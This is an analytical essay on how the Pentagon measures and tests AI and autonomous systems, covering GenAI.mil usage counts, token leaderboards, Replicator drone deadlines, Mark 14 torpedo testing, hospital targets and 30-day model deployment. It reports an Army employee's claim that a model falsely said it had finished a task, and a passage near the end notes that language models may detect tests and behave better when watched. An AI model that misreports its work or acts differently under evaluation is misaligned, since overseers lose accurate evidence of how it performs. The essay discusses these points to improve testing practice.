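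Anyone can check the daily claim with one other published number. By 22 May the platform had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), which took the figure from a post by Michael's own office. That was 164 days after the launch:

57,000,000 ÷ 164 ≈ 348,000 prompts a day

A person who uses a chatbot on a given day sends at least one prompt, so the platform cannot have averaged more than about 350,000 daily users over that period. If nobody worked at weekends, the most it could have averaged on working days is a little under 500,000. The 1.3 million users sent an average of 44 prompts each in more than five months.

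Use in June may have been higher than this average. If it had grown steadily from nothing at the launch, the rate in late May would have been twice the average, or about 700,000 prompts a day. That is still less than half of the minimum that 1.5 million daily users would send. A sudden surge in the following three weeks is possible but unlikely. On 23 June the AI office, CDAO (2026), put the number of people who "have used" the platform at over 1.6 million. If Michael had been right about daily use, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have been using it every day. He was probably speaking loosely and giving the cumulative figure.

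Later figures support this reading. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave the total at the start of July. On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million "have used" the platform and that about half a million were "power users", who seemed to use it almost every day. The number of power users is a third of the number in the June headlines, but it is respectable for a tool less than ten months old and would have been a better figure to publish originally.

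Then, on 24 September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which exceeds Mazol's total of 1.7 million people who had ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it had not changed since July. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) and may have drawn in many newcomers. Or the two officials may have been counting different things, such as people and accounts. If the weekly figure does count people, it is the best evidence so far that GenAI.mil has become a normal office tool, because a weekly count falls when people lose interest.

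Some growth also comes from moving existing users to a new platform. The Air Force is retiring NIPRGPT, its earlier chatbot, in favor of GenAI.mil, and the Navy has made GenAI.mil mandatory. In June the AI office moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. An employee who searched for a travel regulation on the old site in May and on the new one in July may have become a GenAI.mil user just by continuing to use the same search engine.

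### Leaderboards and token budgets

Private companies have gone further and ranked their staff by AI use. They usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text, a few characters long, that AI providers use for billing. Press reports in 2026 described employees at Amazon, Meta and other companies increasing their AI use to climb internal leaderboards, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". This takes little effort, because a programmer can leave an agent running to summarize documents that nobody will read.

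Rewarding token use soon became expensive for the companies. WIRED reported in July that Meta had quietly taken down its leaderboard after encouraging employees to "tokenmaxx", or use as many AI tokens as possible. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive* drew on leaked messages and dashboards from half a dozen firms, including Amazon, Adobe and Atlassian. At one company, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. These bills show that the companies had been rewarding a cost as though it were a benefit, though they don't prove that the work was useless, since productive engineers also use tokens.

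Defenders of such counts argue that they overcome inertia. People stick with familiar tools, the first hour with a new one is often frustrating, and a bit of competition gets them past it. Nobody benefits from a tool they have never opened, so a low count in the first months is useful because it may reveal a base where the site is blocked or a headquarters where nobody knows the rules. Michael said that unclear rules had been the main obstacle before December, and that staff who already used chatbots at home took to GenAI.mil once they had access. If he is right, adoption came mostly from access, which weakens the case for continued pressure.

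The Army has had a similar problem. It gives staff access to Ask Sage, a commercial platform for running various models, with at least 200,000 tokens a month each and automatic top-ups. According to emails seen by WIRED, people who had signed up but seldom used the service received messages encouraging them to use it more. In May the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens. By mid-June the tokens had run out, and the Army's research and engineering command had to tell its people to cut back. The subscription had covered 100 million tokens for the year, enough for 500 people for one month at the minimum allotment.

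Suhy (2026), in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one*, argues that the Army made consumption its proxy for adoption and "then measured its own success by how fast it drained a finite pool". Suhy, the technology chief of the contractor Greystones Group, sees the heavy use at the research command as a sign that AI had reached the people best placed to benefit from it. He may be right, but token figures alone can't show that. An Army employee told WIRED that the tools were unreliable and not particularly useful, and that one model had falsely reported finishing a task. Like Suhy's view, this is one person's account. The shortage itself is not in dispute, and when the limits came back, they applied equally to people tidying slides and people analyzing weapons.

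There is no public evidence so far that soldiers or civilian staff have padded their AI use to improve a figure, but the conditions for it are in place. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, said in April that staff were "pressurized to use it", and future funding is to depend partly on usage. Padding would also be hard to detect from outside, because published totals count pointless and useful prompts alike.

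### Activity, output, outcome and harm

A metric can count activity, output, outcomes or harm. Activity is what people do with a system, and output is what the system produces. Outcomes are what the January strategy calls mission impact. Harm is damage that the system causes or contributes to.

| | Activity | Output | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Patrols, air sorties | Enemy dead reported | Enemy's ability to fight on; safety of villages | Civilians killed |
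| Office chatbot | Log-ins, prompts, tokens | Drafts written, agents built | Correct documents finished sooner | Errors in final documents, leaked data |
| Vehicle detector | Hours of video processed | Vehicles marked | Better decisions by crews | Civilian vehicles marked as military, threats missed |
| Cost of counting | Almost nothing | Low | High; needs a comparison | High; needs investigation |
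| Delay | Minutes | Hours to days | Weeks to years | Long for rare events |
| Gaming | Very easy: use it more | Easy: loosen what qualifies | Harder, if outsiders pick the cases | Easy to hide, hard to deny once someone looks |

Organizations tend to count activity because measuring results costs more and takes longer. To learn whether GenAI.mil improves reports to Congress, the AI office would have to pay experts to grade comparable reports written with and without it. Glassman said that user share was "not really the number I'm super concerned about" and that efficiency mattered more, but he expected few "cold, hard metrics" of efficiency. He suggested that nobody ever measured precisely what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors. This is a fair point about the total benefit, but it doesn't justify failing to measure errors, which is a smaller and easier task.

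The counts that are easiest to collect can rise when a system fails, which is a worse defect than being uninformative. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and the user has to ask twice more, the platform records three prompts instead of one. A detector that marks tractors as military vehicles produces more detections than one that doesn't. Speedy Express had the same problem, with deadlier results. A designer can test any proposed metric by imagining the system at its worst and checking whether the number would rise. If it would, the metric needs to be paired with another that would fall in the same situation.

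Captured weapons could have been such a companion metric in the Mekong Delta, because a unit that shot farmers would not have found many rifles. For GenAI.mil, return visits would serve a similar purpose and take almost no extra work to track. The platform's agent count shows why a second metric is needed. By late April staff had created more than 100,000 agents, which officials presented as a success. By 22 May the platform had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions. That is fewer than nine sessions per agent on average, even if staff had built no more in the meantime, so many of the agents may be experiments that their makers soon abandoned. A companion metric can also be gamed, but faking two numbers consistently is harder than faking one.

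Counting harm directly takes more effort, but it is feasible for an office chatbot. Reviewers could check 1,000 randomly chosen drafts in 250 hours, at 15 minutes each. If a tenth of the drafts contain a serious error, the sample will show the rate to within about two percentage points. The Pentagon had published no such error rate for GenAI.mil when The Next Web looked in June. Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, so a clean result would be falsely reassuring. For targeting software, a designer therefore has to look for bad cases deliberately, by running hard tests and investigating suspected errors.

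Harm counts can also be gamed, because a unit can lower its number by not looking for harm as well as by making the system safer. A unit that starts reporting honestly will at first appear more dangerous than other units, so a commander who punishes high counts will teach people to stop reporting. Finding out whom a strike killed also takes trained staff. WIRED, citing The Intercept, reported in July that the Pentagon had cut staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose job was to help prevent civilian casualties, and was developing an AI tool to speed up the assessments those staff would normally make.

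## Setting the quantity and the deadline

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them, and were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline in August 2025, known deliveries were in the hundreds.

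### Where the number and the date came from

Hicks and her former speechwriter later wrote that the 24-month deadline came from the budget calendar (Hicks and Sherman, 2026, *Move Fast and Scale*). The Pentagon had already sent Congress its request for fiscal year 2024 but was still writing the one for 2025, so existing programs could pay for the first year and the new request for the second. Advisers then looked at what the military services already had under development, and their analysis produced the phrase "multiple thousands", a compromise between what commanders in the Pacific needed and what existing programs might supply.

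Hicks announced the target before anyone had chosen the drones. She had watched officials delay or dilute other leaders' ideas, and she thought a public promise would make that harder. The offices of the three service secretaries received the full speech only the evening before. At the first meeting of senior leaders, a month after the speech, some service chiefs wanted more market research. But Hicks approved the first group of systems shortly before Christmas, less than four months after the speech. The Pentagon usually takes one to two years to identify needs and choose systems to meet them.

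### Hundreds, thousands and "mission accomplished"

The figure of "hundreds" comes largely from T.S. Allen, who until June 2025 directed the first phase of Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. At a Brookings Institution event on 21 August, he said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and that thousands more were coming off the assembly line. "That's a win," he added, as MeriTalk reported. In the trade press, Maher (2025) covered the same remarks under the headline *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*.

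The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites "one former defense official" as saying that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025, and its link leads to the same Brookings event. Allen was describing the position when he left in June, and deliveries may have risen in the last two months. Separately, The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the program had missed its goal, citing people familiar with the matter, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough. A shortfall is therefore very likely, but its size is unknown. The Pentagon classified the exact target, and some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they never learned it.

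Officials described the result in several ways, and some of their descriptions were much easier to satisfy than the original promise.

| Description | Who used it | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands on contract | Allen | Signed orders |
| Hundreds delivered | Allen | Drones handed to troops |
| "Enormous strides" toward fielding thousands | Hegseth, June 2025 | Any large step forward |
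| "Successful transition" | An unnamed defense official, August 2025 | Other offices taking over the systems |
| Faster procurement | Former leaders of the Defense Innovation Unit | Later programs copying the method |

DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that the official who spoke of a transition declined to give figures. Even the second row falls short of what Hicks promised, because a unit that has received a drone may not yet be able to fight with it. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander who counted Replicator's drones among his most lethal equipment, but whose brigade also left a "laundry list" of things to fix.

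The goal in the last row deserves a more sympathetic reading. Hicks had wanted from the beginning to change how the Pentagon buys technology, so her supporters did not invent this goal after missing the other goal. But nobody gave it a number or a date, so it could not fail in August 2025. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, published that September by Harvard's Belfer Center, was more careful. It relayed the Defense Innovation Unit's report that the quantity was on track, and left open whether the Pentagon could repeat the process.

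### Did the deadline produce weak drones?

The Journal also described faults in the equipment. At an exercise in California in August 2025, the rudder of an unmanned boat failed and the boat drifted away. Software on several other boats misidentified objects or missed them. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software to coordinate large numbers of drones from different manufacturers, which was essential to the plan. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* reports that autonomous boats collided after a software glitch in a test off the Californian coast that summer, and that the Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which was also working on Replicator.

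The best evidence against the deadline concerns the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. An Army intelligence analysis suggested that it would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed communications. Its manufacturer, AeroVironment, had improved it after years of work in Ukraine, but according to the Journal's sources, the Army declined to buy the newer version for Replicator because that would have caused delays. If they are right, the deadline led the Army to buy a weaker weapon, which counted as much toward the quantity target as the newer version would have.

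Other weak choices are harder to blame on the deadline. Of the dozen or so systems in the program, three were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials selected them, though a buyer in a hurry should prefer finished products. People involved in Replicator blamed the services for pushing systems that weren't ready. Navy officers, for example, wanted hundreds of small unmanned boats without clearly understanding their limits, and the boats were not designed for long, complex missions in the Pacific. The quantity target may have contributed to the Navy's choice, since a boat that a factory can already build in the hundreds is attractive to a buyer who needs thousands of systems, but that is a guess. The trouble with coordination software would probably have appeared under any schedule, and the deadline only exposed it sooner.

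The Journal's sources also said that the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested platforms and software before buying them. The multitask model predicts this when an employer rewards speed and cannot see how much testing is done. However, nobody has shown that the unit would have tested more if given another year. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, called the delays "totally predictable" and thought the real issue was how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk.

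Replicator's planners had an encouraging precedent in the mine-resistant trucks that Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But they also quote GAO, which noted in 2009 that the truck program relied only on proven technologies and kept its requirements to a minimum. Gates also had an almost unlimited budget, while Replicator had about $1 billion over two years and depended on technology that was still developing.

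Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, foresaw some of the difficulty in October 2023. He told the House Armed Services Committee that attritable drones would probably need several rounds of prototypes before they made much difference in the Pacific, and that their senior advocates would have moved on by then. Hicks, one of those advocates, left office seven months before her deadline.

She answers the critics by saying that a comfortable target would have changed very little. Unmanned aircraft had met resistance in the services for decades. One Navy project for a carrier-based strike drone spent years in development and ended up as a refueling tanker. Hicks and Sherman also point out that Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and no regular one for 2025, so the money did not arrive as planned. A former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration at first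 treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority", and others mentioned wildfires near factories. If these explanations are correct, the shortfall is poor evidence that the target was unreachable when it was set in 2023. But late budgets and changes of administration are common, and a two-year promise made in August 2023 was certain to span an election.

### After Replicator

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command, and gave it less than two years to deliver the drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says Replicator formally ended in late 2025 and attributes its troubles partly to unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home.

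DAWG's funding is unsteady. It received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration then requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of more than 24,000% (DefenseScoop, 2026). All but $1 billion of the request depends on a special budget bill, which looked increasingly unlikely to pass by September, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, would not discuss particular systems because all of them are classified, so outsiders still can't compare deliveries with a goal.

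Marks described a problem that a count of drones would not show. At an exercise in Alabama, Army special forces were using six to eight different systems, each of which required different skills. Troops told him they needed one or two. A fleet of a thousand drones gives the same count whether it has eight types or one, but a fleet with one type is much easier to train for and repair.

Another program, Drone Dominance, holds contests among makers of small drones to decide which companies get its orders. In September the Pentagon announced the winners of the second contest, or "Gauntlet", and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon had fixed the size of the orders in advance, much as Hicks did, but a contest at least shows how the drones perform before the Pentagon buys them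 in bulk, provided that the trials resemble the combat the drones are meant for.

The Pentagon also keeps reorganizing. On 1 July 2026 it put all unmanned systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and set up a team to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later the team's leaders issued a schedule, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October. These deadlines are for building a headquarters, and the command could meet them before anyone has made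 a mixed swarm of drones work together.

### The missed demonstrations of July 2026

Hegseth's January strategy gave each of the seven Pace-Setting Projects until July 2026 to hold a first demonstration with its future users. The Pentagon missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by 18 August, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They argue that the demonstrations should have shown whether the strategy had produced real capability or only sped up the arrival of systems that the Pentagon cannot yet adopt at scale.

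Kane and Chaudhry do not break the miss down by project, and it can't mean the same thing for all seven. GenAI.mil was already in wide use, but that doesn't show whether the software agents for battle management worked in front of a commander.

A team may miss a deadline because it found a serious fault and sensibly held the system back, because it ran out of money, or because its leaders lost interest. Outsiders can't tell which unless someone explains the delay. An unexplained delay also weakens the next deadline, because project leaders have seen that they can miss one without giving a public reason.

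### Waiting times in England

Replicator is a single case, and its data are secret. The English health service provides much better evidence about deadlines, because researchers could compare many hospitals with one another and with hospitals in a neighboring country. From 2001 the government publicly rated hospitals with up to three stars, based mostly on whether they met a few targets, and managers of the worst-rated hospitals could lose their jobs.

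From 1996, ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, shows that some services managed only about 40% until the target began to count toward their star ratings. By 2003 even the worst reported nearly 70%.

Some of that improvement existed only in the records. If a service records its times honestly, the number of arrivals should fall fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, with no sharp drop at eight minutes. Some services' records instead showed a spike just before eight minutes and very few arrivals just after. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Services also differed in when they started the clock and in what share of emergencies they labeled life-threatening, which ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

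England's targets for hospital waiting times had better results. The government cut the longest permitted wait for a planned operation in steps, from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime of targets and sanctions. It found that waits fell in England relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or that patients left in worse health.

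In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for harm from another target, which required emergency rooms to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours. Critics had predicted distortions such as hasty treatment and effort shifted away from other patients. Kelman and Friedman found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the side effects they tested for.

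Later work complicates this result without reversing it. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye's *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) found that departures did bunch before the four-hour mark and that doctors admitted more patients than they otherwise would have. Yet affected patients waited 19 minutes less on average, and their mortality fell by 14%. Averages can also hide severe failures at individual hospitals. Robert Francis's public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust concluded in 2013 that a focus on access targets and finances had contributed to appalling care there.

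The most likely reason for the difference is that a long wait is itself a harm. A patient who gets a new hip after six months instead of 18 has benefited, even if the hospital cared only about its star rating. Hospitals also kept records of deaths and other outcomes, where serious neglect might have shown up. Ambulance crews and dispatchers, however, recorded the times on which the government judged their service, and changing 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 55 helped nobody. Spending on the health service also rose in these years, which made real improvement easier, although it rose in Scotland too.

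By this reasoning, a speed target for military AI should work best where delay itself causes harm. Repairing a known security hole is a good example, since an enemy can use the hole until someone closes it. A speed target is less suitable for a new target-recognition program, because fielding the program early helps only if it works.

### Choosing the form of the target

After choosing a metric, a designer must decide whether to set a fixed date or wait for a readiness event, such as the day an ordinary crew finds vehicles through smoke with its radio links jammed. Tying quantity to such an event prevents the purchase of thousands of drones that cannot do the job. But the event may never come, as with the GPS control system that the Space Force abandoned after 13 years. A reasonable compromise is to fix the date of a decision and let readiness determine the quantity. On that date, somebody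 must buy the system in bulk, pay for specific repairs or cancel it. Under this rule, Replicator's planners could have kept their 24-month deadline and bought fewer Switchblades until the newer version was available.

Thresholds are simple to explain, but they discard information and encourage bunching just before the deadline. Suppose two commands each have ten units that need a security repair within 30 days. In the first, nine units get it in 28 days and the last waits 200. In the second, all ten get it in 32 days. The first command scores 90% and the second scores zero, even though the average wait is about 45 days in the first and 32 in the second. Publishing every unit's waiting time would show this difference and reveal any suspicious cluster of repairs on day 29. The Pentagon's rule that new models arrive within 30 days of release could produce the same kind of cluster.

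A single number also gives people little reason to exceed it. Bevan and Hood note that managers may even hold back, for fear that a good year will lead to a harder target the next year. A range can help if there is a reason for both ends. A drone program might promise at least 800 working systems, the fewest that would be useful, and up to 2,500 if the factories do well. "Multiple thousands" was a loose range, but with no public floor or ceiling it mainly made failure harder to establish. In November 2025, the Army secretary spoke more specifically of buying at least a million drones in two to three years, but that figure doesn't specify how many must work.

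Somebody must also have the authority to move the date. A program manager who can do it alone will be tempted to do it often, and GAO found in July 2026 that some of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programs were postponing interim milestones. But a date that nobody dares to move encourages people to deliver whatever they have by then. The leaders of the new drone command's preparatory team have a fallback if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, writing that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", but they have not allowed for a change in the date. It would be better for an official outside the program to approve any change and to publish the old date, the new date and the reason together, so that a delay to repair a dangerous fault can be distinguished from one that nobody can explain.

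## Deciding how much testing comes first

A team that can't move its delivery date can shorten its tests, and outsiders may not notice until the system fails in use. But plenty of time doesn't guarantee good tests. In the 15 years before the Second World War, the US Navy tried the secret detonator of its newest submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, against a real hull only once, though it could have done so as often as it liked.

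### The Mark 14 torpedo

The detonator was a magnetic exploder, which sensed a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and was supposed to go off under the keel, where a hull has no armor. On 8 May 1926 a torpedo with this device sank an old submarine on the first shot. The success ended realistic testing, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Navy's own history of its Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the weapon.

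The main obstacle was money. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. During the Depression, destroying one in a test was "a risk that only the fearless were willing to run", in the words of a history from the Naval Submarine League. Crews therefore set practice torpedoes to pass under the target, then recovered them. These torpedoes carried a head full of liquid instead of explosive, and expelled the liquid at the end of the run so that they would float. Over the years the bureau raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, so the lighter practice head matched the live warhead less and less closely.

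Engineers at the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, checked how deep torpedoes ran with a recorder that measured water pressure. Water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure on parts of its skin. The engineers had placed both the depth control and the recorder where the pressure was too low by nearly the same amount, so the torpedo ran too deep while the recorder showed the intended depth. They sometimes also fired torpedoes through nets, which measured the depth directly, but they believed the recorder when the two methods disagreed.

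There were warnings in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired in practice off California failed to work properly. Many had hit the seabed 90 feet down and surfaced with mud on their noses, but the officer the bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

Once the war began, submarine crews reported misses from perfect positions. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) recounts that the bureau at first blamed the crews, and that the Navy relieved a number of captains of command for supposed incompetence or timidity. Some of them deserved it. But in June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had his crews fire torpedoes through fishing nets off Australia, and they found that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau, which had admitted to an error of four feet, disputed Lockwood's method.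 It accepted a figure of ten feet only in August, after the head of the Navy intervened. By the time of the net trials, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, a year's production, with little success. At $10,000 each, those torpedoes cost $8 million, which would have paid for a great many live tests.

Correcting the depth exposed a second fault. The magnetic exploder had little chance to go wrong while torpedoes ran far below their targets, but at the right depth it often fired too early. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit if they had not exploded on the way. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic feature that summer, which exposed a third fault, in the mechanical backup that was supposed to fire on contact. In July the *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a tanker and its crew claimed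 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions.

Lockwood's crews then fired torpedoes into a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads onto steel plates, while the bureau fired at armor plates in Chesapeake Bay. Both found that a square hit, the kind captains hoped for, was likely to jam the firing mechanism. The mechanism had worked well in a torpedo that traveled at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 traveled at 46.3 knots, which nearly doubled the forces on impact. A lighter firing pin and a stronger spring solved the problem almost two years into the war.

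The bureau had some reason to doubt its crews. With the same equipment, some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots and others with less than 10%. The statistics also seemed to support the bureau, since a mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes. The Navy's historians concede that such reports were wrong. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope, so the count of hits included some failures. Cox adds that some captains had disabled the magnetic feature without permission, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify the extra torpedoes they used.

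Thrift and secrecy, rather than haste, caused most of the Mark 14 torpedo's problems, and the German navy's torpedoes had nearly the same faults. The case still shows that a long test record can be worthless if every test leaves out the same part of the job. In 1943 the chief of the bureau ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

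### What a team can learn in 30 days

The January strategy's 30-day rule leaves little time to test a new model, and simple probability limits how much a team can learn from a test of that length.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So a team that sees no failures in n trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

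| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the system never fails during testing. If it fails once, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. Even a good system that fails only once in 10,000 uses has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials and being delayed. With the deadline approaching, its project leader would have a strong motive to blame that failure on operator error.

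For a chatbot, 3,000 trials is a modest number. A computer can submit the questions in an afternoon, but grading the answers at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours, or nearly five people working full time for a month. A field trial of a vehicle detector, with a crew, real vehicles and jammed radios, might take half a day, and hardly any test range could run 100 of those a day. The team will not have the full 30 days either, because installation and security checks come out of the same month. If those take 20 days, the team would have to run 300 trials a day instead of 100.

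The rule does not strictly require anyone to test less. Hegseth asked for a schedule that "enables" deployment within 30 days, so a vendor could hand over a model weeks before its release and let the Pentagon start testing early. The Pentagon can also miss the date, as it did when it spent months on security tests of an OpenAI product. No public record shows which tests, if any, an office has dropped to meet the rule. The prediction that offices will drop some is based on their incentives, because a monthly report includes days to deployment but not the number of trials.

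Kane and Chaudhry think that squeezing evaluation into 30 days defeats the rule's purpose. They argue that operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. They also warn that operators will defer too readily to a fluent system that gives exact coordinates. Operators could do both in turn, deferring to the system until its first bad failure and distrusting it afterward. The history of the magnetic exploder supports their point about distrust. By the fall of 1943 the bureau had improved versions ready, but submariners no longer trusted the device, and American submarines fought the rest of the war without it. An organization that wants its people to adopt a technology should worry about losing their trust this way.

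### Which trials count

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from a single drone flight over one road are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The torpedo tests at Newport did not resemble use in the tropics, because the earth's magnetic field slopes steeply at Newport and runs almost level near the equator. The exploder worked much better where the field was steep, so firing another thousand torpedoes at Newport would not have shown how it behaved in the tropics.

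A designer can avoid some of this by listing the conditions that matter before testing begins and setting a minimum number of trials for each. If a vehicle detector must work by day and night, in clear air and smoke, with and without jamming, there are eight combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 in each combination takes 300 trials without a failure, or 2,400 in all. Spreading only 300 trials evenly across the eight would leave fewer than 40 per combination, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

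An update can put the count back to zero, because the earlier trials were of a different system. This can happen even when the component is unchanged, as when the bureau put the same contact exploder into a faster torpedo. Similarly, an unchanged AI model may behave differently with a new camera, new instructions or access to a new database. Old trials keep some value when engineers have good reason to think that a change is minor, but they seldom have such a reason with a newly trained model. If a vendor updates its model every month and a full test takes a month, the testers will finish with each version just as its replacement arrives. Kane and Chaudhry call the older approach "test now, deploy forever" and consider it obsolete for models that change so often.

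Standing tests can reduce the cost of each round of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for formal safety benchmarks in Pentagon testing, partly because they would screen out weak systems before anyone fields them. An office would build such a benchmark once and run it on every new version. But vendors get to know a fixed test and may tune their models to it, so testers need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

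Unlike a torpedo, an advanced language model may be able to tell a test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has found that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This suspicion does not necessarily change their behavior, but if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence of how often it will fail at real work. Testers can make test cases harder to recognize by copying them from records of real tasks. The problem matters most for chatbots and agents, and much less for a program that only marks vehicles in video.

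### The Barrier Removal Board

The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth set up under Michael in January, can waive test rules that are not set by statute. In a speech that month, reported by Lopez, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board can waive only non-statutory rules, so it cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires before a major weapons program enters full production. But much military AI is software that the Pentagon buys or updates outside such programs, and the rules for testing it come mostly from the Pentagon's own directives. The board therefore has the most power over this software, which is the kind of system Hegseth most wants to speed up.

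Some of those rules should be removed. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the 30-day rule but say that removing non-statutory barriers was long overdue. Hegseth also wants offices to accept one another's security authorizations, and a second office learns very little by repeating an identical check on an identical system.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy mentions no compensating controls, which are safeguards that substitute for the ones waived. If the board waived a field trial of a planning tool, for instance, it could limit the tool to one headquarters, have an officer check every output, and set a later date for the trial. The board is free to attach such conditions, but the strategy doesn't require them.

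No waiver of a particular test rule appears to have become public. The board may have waived few of these rules, or it may not announce its decisions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the system's name, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. If Congress received the same three facts about every waived AI test, it could see whether the board mostly removes duplicate paperwork or mostly removes tests.

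### What GAO found in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its review of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The auditors surveyed ten organizations: the five military services, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one of its own uses of AI.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states that four of the ten programs reported having no requirements for their system that matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, six broad principles that date from 2021. Those four systems may still have had safety requirements, since a program can have technical limits that nobody has tied to the tenets. Four of the ten programs had not identified operational risks. Seven reported that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs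 after deployment, and three did not know. Nine, however, had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

Ten cases out of at least 378 cannot show how common these gaps are, as GAO cautioned. The auditors ran the survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth ordered the speed metrics, so the metrics cannot have caused the gaps it found. Instead, the survey is evidence that several offices were already unsure what they required of their systems before the pressure to move faster began.

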